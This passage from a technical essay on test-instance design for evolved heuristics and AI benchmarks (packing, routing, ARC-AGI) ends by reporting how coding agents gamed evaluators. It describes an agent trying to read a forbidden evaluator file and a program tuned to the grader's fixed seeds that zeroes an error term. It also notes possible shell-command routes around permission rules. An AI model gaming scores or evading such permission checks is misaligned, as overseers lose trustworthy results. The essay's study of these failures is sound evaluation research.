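| FirstFit | 2.93 | 4.10 | 2.05 | 0.45 | 3.70 |
| BestFit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 |
| Heuristic from EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 |
| Heuristic from ReEvo | 5.47 | 6.54 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 3.22 |

BestFit wastes ten times as much on triangular sizes as on exponential ones, so these lists are not equally hard. The ranking of solvers also depends on the distribution, since both evolved heuristics beat BestFit on lognormal sizes and lose to it on the other four. Comparing only BestFit and FirstFit would not reveal this, because BestFit wins on all five. The reference solvers should therefore work on different principles, and for packing the two-threshold rule would be a useful addition. List length matters too, because c12 and BestFit swap ranks at about 90 items.

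If systems rank differently on different parts of a proposed family, its author can either split the family and make a separate claim for each part, or keep the broad family and require an improvement on the whole mixture. Either choice is defensible if the author makes it before seeing the results.

A last check is for shortcuts, which are ways to score well on the generator's output without handling the difficulty in the definition. Suppose a generator creates packing lists with a known perfect answer by cutting full bins into pieces. If its author forgets to shuffle the pieces, a program that fills one bin after another packs every list perfectly without having to handle uncertainty about later items. Or if every list has exactly 5,000 items, a program can count bins to estimate when the list will end and change its strategy just before.

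The practical way to find shortcuts is to try to beat the baselines with the shortest possible program that exploits known facts about the generator. The two-threshold rule is such a program, although Herrmann and Pallez wrote it only after the search. They conclude from its success that the two FunSearch families are fairly simple. Whether a threshold tied to the smallest item counts as a shortcut depends on how the problem family is defined. A warehouse that never ships anything smaller than 20 units should use such a threshold. If the minimum size is only an accident of an old benchmark, the generator needs to produce smaller items too.

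### How many visible instances, and how varied

The five lists behind c14 contained a total of 25,000 items. On lists that long, lucky sequences largely cancel out, so five lists can give a fairly steady average. But all five came from one distribution. A hundred more from the same source would have made the score more precise without penalising a rule that depends on small items being rare. Exposing what a candidate relies on requires instances of different kinds.

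Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI studied how the number of training instances affects performance on new ones. They created CoinRun and later Procgen, video games in which a program generates the levels. They trained neural networks to play a fixed number of levels, then tested them on new ones. Networks trained on few levels did well on those but much worse on new levels. Test scores rose with the number of training levels, but a gap remained even with quite large training sets. These results don't indicate how many instances a heuristic needs, because a neural network can memorise far more than a short packing rule can.

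Liu and colleagues' packing results suggest that more varied visible instances can lead to a much better heuristic. On the distributions in the table, EoH's heuristic wasted 4.78 per cent on average, against 1.95 per cent for BestFit. EoH-S, a related system that evolves a set of complementary heuristics, used 128 varied lists, and its best single heuristic wasted 1.83 per cent. The two systems also search differently, so the varied lists may not account for the whole improvement.

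Variety can also be measured, as Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026) did in *MOSAIC* for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They describe each instance by features, such as how the distances between cities are distributed, and divide the possible feature values into cells. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one instance. For trips through 50 cities, three earlier methods of generating instances filled between 3 and 25 per cent of the cells, and their own filled 33 per cent. Full coverage is impossible because some combinations of features cannot occur together. Coverage is useful for finding gaps in a visible set, but it does not show whether the set is representative, because it counts all cells equally, whether real instances fall into them often or never.

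### What an average hides

Most searches combine the scores on all visible instances into one average. An average can rise although most instances gain nothing. In an invented example with 50 routing instances, a new program shortens five routes by 20 per cent and lengthens the other 45 by 1 per cent. The average improvement is

(5 × 20 − 45 × 1) / 50 = 1.1 per cent,

and a search that looks only at averages accepts a program that is worse in nine cases out of ten.

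Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in a real run, described in *Accelerating Dynamic Route Re-solving via Robust Solver Evolution in Automatic Heuristic Design*. They used EoH to evolve a heuristic that guides a route-improvement program, with 50 random instances of 200 stops as the visible set. They then measured the solvers from the start of the run, the fifth iteration and the tenth on each instance. Routes became clearly shorter on fewer and fewer instances, while most barely changed or became longer. The larger improvements came mainly on instances that took longer to solve.

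It helps to look at the change on every instance and count how many improve and how many get worse. Expressing each score relative to a reference solver's score on the same instance also helps keep large instances from dominating just because their numbers are larger. Relative scores alone don't remove the problem, as the magnet kernel's win on one small lattice showed.

Using the worst score instead of the average goes too far in the other direction, because one freak instance can then decide every comparison. Liu and colleagues began with a worst-case objective but used the mean during the search, since the minimum made selection unstable. Ma and colleagues chose something in between for solving time. They put the instances into m groups, sort the groups' average times from slowest to fastest, t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ … ≥ tₘ, and compute

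w = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tᵣ) / r, with r = m/2 rounded up.

This is the average time of the slower half. The search tries to lower w and the spread between groups, alongside the usual score for route length.

They also set aside half of the 50 instances as gate instances. The search scores new candidates on five groups of five instances and uses the other five groups, the gate instances, to decide which candidates survive. They tried other proportions too, but an even split gave the fastest solvers for both systems they tested.

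They wanted to replan a route quickly when customers move, cancel or place new orders while the van is on its way. Together, the changes made replanning 2.2 times as fast on average in one search framework and 4.4 times as fast in another. Average route length rose by at most about 2 per cent in any scenario. To separate the effects, they removed one part at a time from one of their systems, on routes of 500 stops. Removing the gate instances made replanning take 12 to 32 per cent longer, while removing the two solving-time criteria from the score made it take 34 to 75 per cent longer.

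Most of these tests used altered versions of the same 50 instances, including the 25 that had guided the search, so they measure robustness to changes rather than transfer to new routes. Six instances from TSPLIB, a public library of routing problems, are a better test of transfer. The average speed-up on altered versions of those six was 1.89.

### Searching for instances that break the incumbent

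Designers can search for the kinds of instance missing from the visible set instead of guessing them. RAISE starts from the five Weibull lists and evolves packing heuristics in the usual way. Every five generations, it runs a second, much smaller search for a list on which the current best heuristic does badly. This search needs no language model. It builds new size distributions by mixing nine basic shapes, such as "mostly small items" or "two separate clusters", and keeps the mixtures that cause the most waste. RAISE then adds the list on which the heuristic did worst to the visible set and scores all its heuristics again.

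MOSAIC applies the idea to pairs of heuristics. A language model writes a function that creates and alters instances, and an evolutionary loop uses this function to find instances where the first heuristic does much better than the second. It then searches for instances where the second does much better. The system sorts the instances into cells by their features and keeps the best heuristic for each cell. It produces a small portfolio of heuristics. All of them run on each new instance, and the best solution counts.

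Both teams measured what the search for instances contributes by switching it off:

| System and measure | Fixed visible set | With instance search |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE: average waste on five other distributions, all sizes and capacities | 3.60% | 1.95% |
| MOSAIC: average excess over the optimal round trip | 10.24% | 9.57% |

The effect on packing is large, partly because heuristics from a single Weibull distribution are so poor to begin with. BestFit, a simple baseline, wastes 2.10 per cent on average over the same lists, so RAISE beats it by much less than it beats other evolved heuristics. With 1,000 items per list, BestFit was slightly better than RAISE for three of the four capacities. In MOSAIC, the instance search mattered less than how the system stores its heuristics. When Gungordu and colleagues replaced the cells with one common population, the excess rose to 13.12 per cent.

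RAISE's advantage also depends on a setting, ε, that limits how far a new list may differ from the original ones. Liu and colleagues tried four values for packing. On lists of 5,000 items with capacity 200, the average waste was 2.86, 1.67, 2.02 and 1.93 per cent in order of increasing ε. BestFit wasted 1.95 per cent, less than two of the four settings. The headline results use the second value, which did best on these same test lists. If those results guided the choice, the lists acted as gate instances and 1.67 per cent is somewhat too low.

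The abstract states that existing methods "degrade by up to 19×" under a change of distribution. That number comes from comparing two heuristics on the same lists of exponential sizes, where EoH's wasted 5.30 per cent and a RAISE heuristic wasted 0.27 per cent. It does not measure how much worse EoH's heuristic did on those lists than on Weibull lists.

The benefit was small outside packing. In a job-shop problem, where jobs pass through several machines, RAISE's schedules on ten machines were only 0.1 per cent shorter than EoH's. With twenty machines, they were 0.9 per cent shorter than ReEvo's, the better of the two other methods. In vehicle routing with 15 vehicles, EoH slightly outperformed RAISE. Heuristics evolved on one distribution already performed fairly well on the others in these problems, so the search for harder instances had little room to improve them.

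DHEvo takes the opposite approach and keeps instances on which heuristics do well. It evolves diving heuristics, which help a mixed-integer solver find a good solution early by rounding one variable after another. In each iteration, the system pairs instances with heuristics, favours the pairs with the best scores, and develops new heuristics from them. Zhang and colleagues assume that high-scoring instances are structurally typical of the family, and that averaging over all instances lets odd ones dominate. They report better results than hand-designed heuristics and earlier language-model methods, testing on 100 instances from each of four families.

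The assumption is questionable, because an instance can produce high scores simply by being easy. Zhang and colleagues link high scores to instances whose optimal value changes little when fractions are allowed, which is one thing that makes an instance easy. Selecting instances by high scores may therefore remove the difficulty the definition was meant to capture. A heuristic from such a search needs a final test on instances that nobody selected by score.

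### Adversarial instances and the boundary of the family

A search for failures has the reverse weakness, because it may find instances that never occur in practice. Almost any useful heuristic performs very badly on some instance. For example, if all the items are smaller than b, the two-threshold packing rule can use c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary, where c is the capacity. For a capacity of 100 and b = 21, that is 27 per cent too many. An unrestricted adversary would find such a list and push the optimisation away from the rule, even though the Weibull family hardly ever produces one.

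RAISE's answer is the limit ε. It represents each size distribution as a vector and measures the distance d between two of them as the mean absolute difference of their entries. If a proposed distribution p lies further than ε from the nearest original one, q, RAISE pulls it back to

q + (ε / d) · (p − q),

which points in the same direction but lies exactly at distance ε. When Liu and colleagues switched this step off, average waste rose to 5.96 per cent, which is worse than having no adversary at all (3.60 per cent). They attribute this to instances far outside the normal range.

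A second experiment weakens that explanation. It kept the adversary but removed the check on distance, and waste rose only from 1.95 to 2.01 per cent. If distant instances do so much damage, removing either safeguard should have raised waste noticeably. Differences between individual runs may explain part of the discrepancy, as the uneven results for the four values of ε also suggest.

The written definition can limit the adversary more directly. If the adversary may change only the things listed as varying in the definition, and only within the stated ranges, everything it finds belongs to the family. An absurd instance then means the definition is wrong, and whoever wrote it can correct the ranges before continuing. The adversary may still find rare instances, since a definition that allows anything from 50 to 5,000 parcels a day may include days that happen once in ten years.

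Adversarial instances belong among the visible instances. Because they were selected for difficulty, the average score on them does not estimate the expected score on the family. MOSAIC uses its evolved instances to guide the search, separate validation instances to determine the final portfolio, and further instances with standard city layouts to produce the reported scores.

Going beyond the family also means worse results for users who don't need the extra range. On lognormal sizes, the RAISE heuristic that did best overall wasted 1.25 per cent, while ReEvo's narrower heuristic wasted 0.71 per cent. A warehouse whose parcels always follow that distribution would be better off with ReEvo's.

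## Choosing hidden instances: new draws, new sizes and new kinds

A hidden instance can differ from the visible ones only in its random details, or it can be a different kind of problem. How much it differs determines what a good result on it shows. A packing heuristic that does well on new lists from the generator used for the visible instances will probably do well on more such lists, but a warehouse may also need to know whether the heuristic can handle a new customer's parcels.

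### A ladder of distance

Suppose that a search has evolved a packing heuristic on lists of 5,000 items with Weibull sizes. The final hidden instances could lie at any of four distances from those lists:

| Hidden instances | Example | What a pass supports | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random draws | More lists of 5,000 Weibull items | The gain holds for lists of exactly this sort | The gain was luck, or the heuristic fits particular visible lists |
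| New sizes | Lists of 300 and 20,000 items | The gain holds over roughly that range of lengths | A constant suits one length, or short lists leave little room for improvement |
| A new data distribution | Lognormal sizes | The gain does not depend on Weibull sizes | The heuristic exploits a regularity of the visible data, which may be just what some users want |
| A new kind of problem with the same difficulty | Jobs that go to machines as they arrive, with later jobs still unknown | The method copes with an unknown future in more than one problem | The method works only for bins, or lacks knowledge that the new problem requires |

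Testing on a new kind of problem makes sense only for a system that can take on different kinds, such as a general search method, a learning algorithm or an AI agent. A heuristic that scores bins, for example, cannot run on a machine-scheduling problem.

Failures are harder to interpret when the hidden instances differ more from the visible ones. If the heuristic loses its advantage on lognormal lists, it may be fitted to the particular visible lists, or it may be a sound rule for Weibull sizes that does not work elsewhere. A second hidden set of new Weibull lists separates these explanations, so anyone who runs a distant test should run a near one too. The starting system also has to run on every set, because distant instances may be harder for all programs, and then a lower score alone does not show that the gain has gone.

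Distant tests also need several settings. Suppose that the true gain varies between settings with standard deviation b, and between instances within one setting with standard deviation w. The average gain over k randomly chosen settings, with n instances each, then has a standard error of

√( b²/k + w²/(k·n) ).

If scores have a standard deviation of b = 10 points between distributions and w = 20 points within each one, a hundred instances from one new distribution give a standard error of 10.2 points, while five instances from each of twenty distributions give 3 points. Adding instances from a single distribution can't reduce the error caused by differences between distributions.

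### How gains fade in competitive programming

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured how far a gain carries. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 64 problems from programming contests, and then gave it four test problems for each original:

- the same problem, to be solved in C++ instead of Python;
- the same computation with a new story around it, but the same input format and tests;
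- a different problem that needs the same type of algorithm;
- a recent contest problem chosen without regard to the original.

The C++ versions and the new stories are altered copies of visible instances, so they are even closer to those instances than new random draws would be. The unrelated problems are roughly new draws from the family of contest problems, but they are harder, with an average difficulty rating of 2,076 compared with 1,706 for the originals.

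The researchers compared three ways of learning. In imitation (supervised fine-tuning), the model learns to reproduce reference solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own programs and receives a reward only if they pass the tests. The third way, in-context learning, leaves the model unchanged and puts the solved original into the prompt. Longer training usually raises the scores on old and new problems together, so the researchers compared the two trained models at stages where they did equally well on the originals. These are the percentages of single attempts that passed:

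| | Original | In C++ | New story | Same type of algorithm | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Imitation | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| Solved original in the prompt | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |

The two trained models have nearly the same visible scores, but the imitating model gained nothing on unrelated problems, while the other model gained 13 points. Both models would have passed a hidden test that only changed the programming language. With 64 problems in each column, a pass rate has a standard error of up to about 6 points, so differences of three or four points mean little.

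Zhang and colleagues also looked at why programs failed. In C++, 17.6 per cent of the imitation-trained model's programs did not compile, compared with 5.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that imitation had taught the model surface patterns of Python. When problems were rewritten with new stories, programs usually failed because the model chose the wrong algorithm. Both trained models had become much better at choosing the right algorithm for the original wording, but on the rewritten problems the imitation-trained model was hardly better at this than the untrained one.

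The ranking of methods also depends on how far the new problem is from the original. Including a solved original in the prompt gives the best result on new stories and the worst on unrelated problems. For problems with the same type of algorithm, the paper gives 17 per cent in one table and 10 in another, both below the untrained model's result. With code alone in place of the reasoning in the prompt, the pass rate on new stories was 64 per cent. Adding pseudocode and a hint about how the two problems were related raised it to 80 per cent, but the rate on the more distant problems stayed around 10 per cent. Someone who tuned prompts only on rewritten stories would see a large held-out improvement that doesn't carry over to new problems.

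Hints during reinforcement learning had a similar effect. With them, the model reached 60 per cent on the originals after 60 or 70 training steps instead of 170. It did about as well as before in C++ and on new stories, but worse on the other two sets.

The study's results on altered copies are more dependable than its results on more distant problems. Reinforcement learning kept its lead on the altered copies when Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 256 original problems, and again with a different model. But all the methods had similar scores on the more distant problems in these repeats, so the 13-point advantage on unrelated problems may be specific to the main experiment.

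### Competitions that chose their distance early

The organisers of the 2007 International Timetabling Competition published some problem instances and kept others back, then ran the finalists' programs on the hidden ones. The hidden instances were new examples of the same timetabling problems, so they tested whether a solver had become too specialised to the published data.

The 2011 Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge went much further by testing methods on new kinds of problem. Entrants wrote a general search method that chose among ready-made operations through a common interface, without information about the kind of problem it was solving. They could develop it on four problem domains, including bin packing and personnel scheduling. The organisers then added two hidden domains, the travelling salesman problem and vehicle routing. The common software allowed every method to run on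 a domain its author had never seen. But the test sampled only two hidden domains, however many instances each contained.

In the same year, Shimon Whiteson and colleagues described "evaluation overfitting" in reinforcement learning, where researchers tune a learning algorithm to suit the one environment they evaluate it in. They proposed drawing environments from a distribution and evaluating the algorithm on fresh draws. The algorithm may still adapt to each new environment, since that is its purpose, but the test detects adaptations that its designer made in advance.

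### Settings that an optimiser can guess

Keeping a setting secret achieves little if it comes from a short public list. One of the GPU kernels described earlier included code tuned for a hidden hash width, because a published standard uses that width.

Array sizes are just as predictable when programmers favour powers of two. There are only nine powers of two from 16 to 4,096. A program with tuned code for all nine will pass at whichever one the evaluators hide, even if its fallback for other sizes is slow or wrong. If the evaluators can choose any whole number in that range, those nine sizes cover only 0.2 per cent of the possibilities.

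Sizes such as 192 (3 × 64) and 1,536 (3 × 512) are useful because they are not powers of two. They bypass any branch written for powers of two, and a Fourier transform that repeatedly halves its data cannot halve it evenly once it reaches the factor of 3. A program that processes data in blocks of 128 also has to handle 192 as one and a half blocks. But 1,536 fills exactly twelve blocks, so it does not test a partly filled block. The prime number 1,531 would test how a program handles both partly filled blocks and sizes that are not powers of two.

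These sizes could end up on a menu of sizes too, since real neural networks use layers 192 and 1,536 numbers wide. It is safer to specify a range and draw sizes from it at random, ideally after the search has ended. The unusual sizes must belong to the family, though. If users always pad their data to a power of two, a slow result at 1,531 doesn't matter.

### ARC-AGI-2: hidden tasks that resemble the public ones

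The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs, have used both near and distant hidden sets. In ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. The evaluation sets contain 120 public, 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that, of the two hidden sets, the semi-private tasks supply the leaderboard scores during a competition and the private tasks determine the final ranking. A team can keep whichever version scores higher on the semi-private tasks, so these tasks can act as gate instances. The 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the best scored 24 per cent on the private tasks.

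*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a harness in which language models propose up to 29 answers to each puzzle, working from text, images or code. Judge models then compare the reasoning behind the answers and choose two. Land measured a score of 76.1 per cent on the public tasks, and ARC Prize measured 72.9 per cent on the hidden, semi-private ones.

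The difference of 3.2 points is well within chance. With 120 tasks in each set, its standard error is

√(0.761 × 0.239 / 120 + 0.729 × 0.271 / 120) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 points, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about −8 to 14. The scores are compatible with no generalisation gap at all, but also with a gap of more than ten points. The gain itself is clearer, as the best single model on the semi-private leaderboard had 54.2 per cent, 18.7 points less than Land's system.

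The system's costs differed more than its scores, at $19.69 per task on the public set and $38.99 per task on the semi-private set. The system stops early when its first answers agree, so the higher cost may mean they agreed less often on the unseen tasks, although the two runs may also have differed in other ways.

Public and hidden scores can match closely even when a developer has prepared the system for the whole type of task. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a developer could do this. A model invents new puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that worked. Millions of such puzzles could cover the task space so densely that the hidden puzzles closely resemble ones the model has trained on. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, perhaps unintentionally.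 Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own number-to-colour mapping, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

That observation shows that the model knew the format, which is public, but not that anyone trained it on millions of generated puzzles. Such training would undermine only some claims. A system may legitimately practise on a great many ARC-style puzzles if the claim is only that it can solve them. The training would be a problem for the foundation because the foundation wants to measure how well a system handles tasks nobody prepared it for.

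### ARC-AGI-3: hidden games unlike the public ones

The foundation therefore deliberately made the hidden set different from the public one in its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models through their providers' interfaces, and 55 fully private games for the competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

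The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed it on first contact.

A level's score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a strong human tester used h actions and the system used a, the score is

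(h / a)²,

with a cap for systems that are faster than people. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1 per cent, and later levels count for more than early ones. A score of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the system completed 60 per cent of the games.

Scores on the public games are almost no evidence of transfer here. To show this, the foundation published a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games. The program can do nothing in a game for which it has no recording. The official leaderboard never reports public scores.

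A harness from Duke University was built around three public games and then tested on the other public games, which its designers had not seen. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, where the model alone scored zero. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that performance on seen games does not translate to unseen ones. Its own example is more mixed, because neither game was among the three that the harness targeted, yet the harness helped on one of them. Results can differ this much between new games, so a hidden set needs many of them.

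Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes a much more general system, a coding agent that models each game as a program and checks the program against its observations. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed every public level at about 99 per cent of human efficiency. Rodionov interprets this result only as saturation of the public set. The language model is newer than the games, so its training data may have included them, and nobody had tested the agent on hidden games.

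OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same language model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in ARC Prize's minimal harness and 7.8 per cent on the official leaderboard, which uses semi-private games. The hidden games are harder by design, so the 5.5-point difference doesn't show how much the model overfitted to the public ones. A hidden set that is deliberately different can still be used to rank systems against each other, but subtracting its scores from the public scores doesn't separate overfitting from difficulty.

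The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long. OpenAI found that two general settings of its programming interface, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages instead of dropping them, raised the public score substantially, to 38.3 per cent.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 ARC Prize tested the newer GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games both ways. Astra reached 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Each figure is the best of six runs at different levels of reasoning effort. Taking the best makes little difference in the Provider Adapter harness, where the other five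 runs scored between 96.7 and 98.6 per cent, but the Standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

The hidden games were the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness and the effort setting. OpenAI's July experiment had shown that the two features help on public games, and ARC Prize's runs then showed a large benefit on hidden games. The benefit of the harness change therefore seems to transfer from public to hidden games, although the model was different. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts such features if they are open to all users and were not developed for the benchmark. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

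Models should be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. This is still a very large gain over Sol on games unlike the public ones, and the best model at the benchmark's release had scored only 0.5 per cent.

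The result supports a claim about short, unfamiliar games with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize calls it meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. Keeping the games hidden also doesn't rule out training on similar ones, since any developer could generate games in the public format. Giving the hidden games different mechanics makes such training less useful but doesn't prevent it.

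### Testing what the optimiser was never asked to do

Someone whose program fails on hidden instances very different from those used in optimisation may object that the optimisation didn't reward success on such instances. This was the case with AlphaEvolve's tiling programs, which the evaluator had scored only on perfect squares.

The objection to distant tests is right if the claim covers only instances like the visible ones, and such a test could then even reject the best program for the job. But someone who claims to have "a better packing heuristic" can't reasonably object to a test on lognormal sizes. With ARC-AGI-3, the claim is about unfamiliar games, so a hidden set of familiar ones wouldn't test it.

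Designers can prevent much of the dispute by telling the optimiser what range its program must handle. For example, they can say that the kernel must be fast for any number of tables from 2 to 8, without revealing that the hidden test uses 5. If the optimiser still tunes only for 2, it is fair to fail its program.

Test designers should also check that success on the hidden instances is possible. In ARC-AGI-3, people with no preparation complete the hidden games, which shows that it is reasonable to expect a system to do so. For a packing test, some reference solver should beat the starting program on the new distribution. If no known method does, a candidate's failure to improve there is weak evidence about how it was optimised.

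Tests outside the stated family can still be informative if nobody treats them as a pass or a fail. If a heuristic wins on Weibull lists but loses on lognormal ones, a warehouse has reason to test the heuristic again before using it for a new customer.

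## Keeping the hidden instances out of the search

Hidden instances are useful only while the optimiser has no access to their content, which can leak even if nobody opens the hidden file. A language model that writes candidates may encounter that content in source code, instructions, error messages, notes from earlier runs or its training data. Each of these routes needs its own safeguard, and none of the safeguards blocks its route completely.

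| Route | How hidden content gets through | Safeguard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator source code | The code contains the test cases, or the random seeds that produce them | A separate scoring service, or permission rules that block reading | The evaluator still has to run the candidate on the hidden inputs |
| Task description | The text names a hidden setting, as in three of the GPU kernel tasks | State only the permitted range, and search the text for hidden values | Settings that the optimiser can guess |
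| Detailed feedback and logs | An error message includes the size of a hidden input | Return only an overall result | Each result still carries some information |
| Shared memory between runs | Notes from one run describe its final test | A clean workspace, with a list of what each run may read | Programs carried over from earlier runs, and people's memories |
| Public repositories | Someone uploads the hidden cases with the rest of the code | Private storage, or instances generated after the search ends | Regularities of a public generator |
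| Model training data | The model learned the tasks and their solutions during training | Instances newer than the model | New tasks that closely resemble old ones |

### Blocking the routes during a search

The most thorough way to protect evaluator code is to run it as a scoring service on another machine. The optimiser submits a candidate, and the service runs it on the hidden cases and returns only the result. The candidate itself remains a risk because it must receive the hidden inputs, so the service should run it without network access, delete everything it writes, and keep the correct answers in a separate process. KernelBench, an earlier benchmark for GPU kernels, lacked this separation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that KernelBench's evaluator ran the reference kernel before the candidate, so a candidate could pick up the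 reference results instead of computing its own.

Many searches run on a single machine and rely on permission rules instead. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such rules for EvoTrias, their system for evolving programs with a coding agent. A separate program checks each action before the agent can carry it out. It stops the agent from reading or searching the evaluator's files, and it limits the agent's command line to running the evaluator and creating folders for its own attempts. The agent's instructions also prohibit reading the evaluator, but in one logged run an agent tried to open the evaluator file anyway, and the rule stopped it.

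Permission rules block only the means of access that their writers anticipated. Ai and colleagues report that CORAL, a rival system, guards its private folder with a rule for one file-reading tool but leaves the command line unrestricted. An agent could probably read the folder with an ordinary shell command. EvoTrias may also have a gap, because it skips any rule that crashes. If the rule protecting the evaluator crashed, the agent's normal permissions would apply and might allow the read.

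EvoTrias also lets each agent read its own folder and the earlier programs that the system selected for it, but no other results from the run. The same restriction can keep the results of one run's final test out of the next run, but it can't remove information from the programs themselves. If an earlier search tuned a constant to the hidden cases, anyone who reuses the code also reuses the constant. An engineer who remembers which cases failed last time can pass on similar information without any file.

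Feedback on visible instances can be as detailed as the optimiser needs, but feedback on held-out instances should be sparse. A message such as "out of memory at size 1,531" reveals a size that the test designer chose with care. EvoTrias returns only whether a candidate is valid, its score and some aggregate measurements. Even a single score reported to six decimal places can distinguish a million outcomes, while an accept-or-reject decision distinguishes two.

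If a generator exists, the organisers can draw the final hidden instances after the search ends, so none can leak before then. They should fix the generator in advance so that nobody can adjust it to suit the winning program. They also need a seed that nobody can predict, such as the result of a later lottery draw, because a program that contains the generator and guesses the seed can produce the whole test. Drawing the instances late does not remove any shortcuts that the generator builds into them.

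### What happened when agents could read the evaluator

Some search systems give the evaluator's code to the language model on purpose. According to Ai and colleagues, CORAL places it in every agent's workspace, and AdaEvolve includes it in the prompt that asks for new ideas when progress stalls. To measure the effect of this access, the researchers used a signal-processing task in which a program must smooth a noisy signal. The score combines smoothness, tracking error, false reversals of direction, correlation and noise reduction.

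The original evaluator uses five signals: a sine wave with a trend, a mixture of frequencies, a chirp (a tone whose frequency changes steadily), a series of steps and a random walk. Fixed seeds make these signals identical every time. Each has a different length, from 500 to 900 samples, so the length alone identifies the signal.

The experiment compared three systems. In CORAL-1, one coding agent manages the whole search and writes the candidates. CORAL-4 runs four such agents at once and takes the best of their final scores. EvoTrias uses coding agents only to write candidates and notes, while separate software manages the search. Each system ran three times with the evaluator's code protected and three times with it exposed. In the exposed runs, prompts pointed the agents to the code and encouraged them to read it.

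The researchers then scored each run's final program on three sets:

- the five original signals;
- 25 fresh signals, five from each of the original families, with new lengths, shapes and noise levels;
- 20 shifted signals from ten families, five of them new, with additional types of noise and with smoothing windows of 9 to 67 samples instead of always 20.

These are the average scores with the code protected and then exposed, with the change in brackets:

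| System | Original signals | Fresh signals | Shifted signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL-1 | 0.664 → 0.793 (+0.129) | 0.646 → 0.750 (+0.104) | 0.639 → 0.705 (+0.066) |
| CORAL-4 | 0.708 → 0.789 (+0.081) | 0.716 → 0.756 (+0.040) | 0.731 → 0.711 (−0.020) |
| EvoTrias | 0.733 → 0.803 (+0.070) | 0.732 → 0.745 (+0.013) | 0.741 → 0.721 (−0.020) |
| Average change | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

Exposure raised every system's score on the original signals, but on average almost none of that gain carried over to the shifted signals. Only CORAL-1 improved there, by 0.066. It also had the lowest scores without the code, so it may have had the most to learn about the task from seeing it, but three runs per setting are too few to confirm this. The losses of 0.020 could be chance, because scores varied by more than that between sets of runs. In another experiment in the paper, three more protected runs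 of EvoTrias averaged 0.760 on the original signals instead of 0.733.

More than half of the average gain remained on the fresh signals. Someone whose signals always come from the five original families would therefore do better with the programs from the exposed runs. But those programs' original scores were less reliable, exceeding their fresh scores by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.004 for the protected runs.

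One of CORAL-1's exposed programs shows how an agent can use this access. It contains the comment "Tuned per signal type against the grader's fixed seeds". The program works out which of the five families a signal resembles and applies a filter tuned for that family. It scored 0.809 on the original signals, 0.784 on the fresh ones and 0.688 on the shifted ones. For signals of fewer than 500 samples it uses only a crude filter because, according to a comment, the original evaluator has none that short. The fresh set could not reveal this weakness because its shortest signal has 529 samples, while the shortest in the shifted set has 457.

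The same program also copies the last input sample to the end of its output, which sets one of the evaluator's error terms to zero. All three sets use the same scoring code, so this trick presumably raised the held-out scores too. Part of the gain on fresh signals may therefore come from exploiting the score rather than from better filtering.

As a control, the researchers compared exposed and protected runs on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, which has no test cases to memorise. The scores differed by less than 1 per cent, as the researchers' explanation predicts. But the control is weak because there was little room for improvement. In the paper's main protected runs, all three systems already averaged within 0.5 per cent of the best result.

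### Public rules and private cases

Evaluator code contains the rules of the task as well as the test cases. In the signal-processing task, the rules determine how the program's output lines up with its input and how heavily a delay is penalised compared with a false reversal. Without the rules, an optimiser has to guess what its users want. CORAL-1's gain on the shifted signals suggests that this information can help, even if part of the gain came from tricks.

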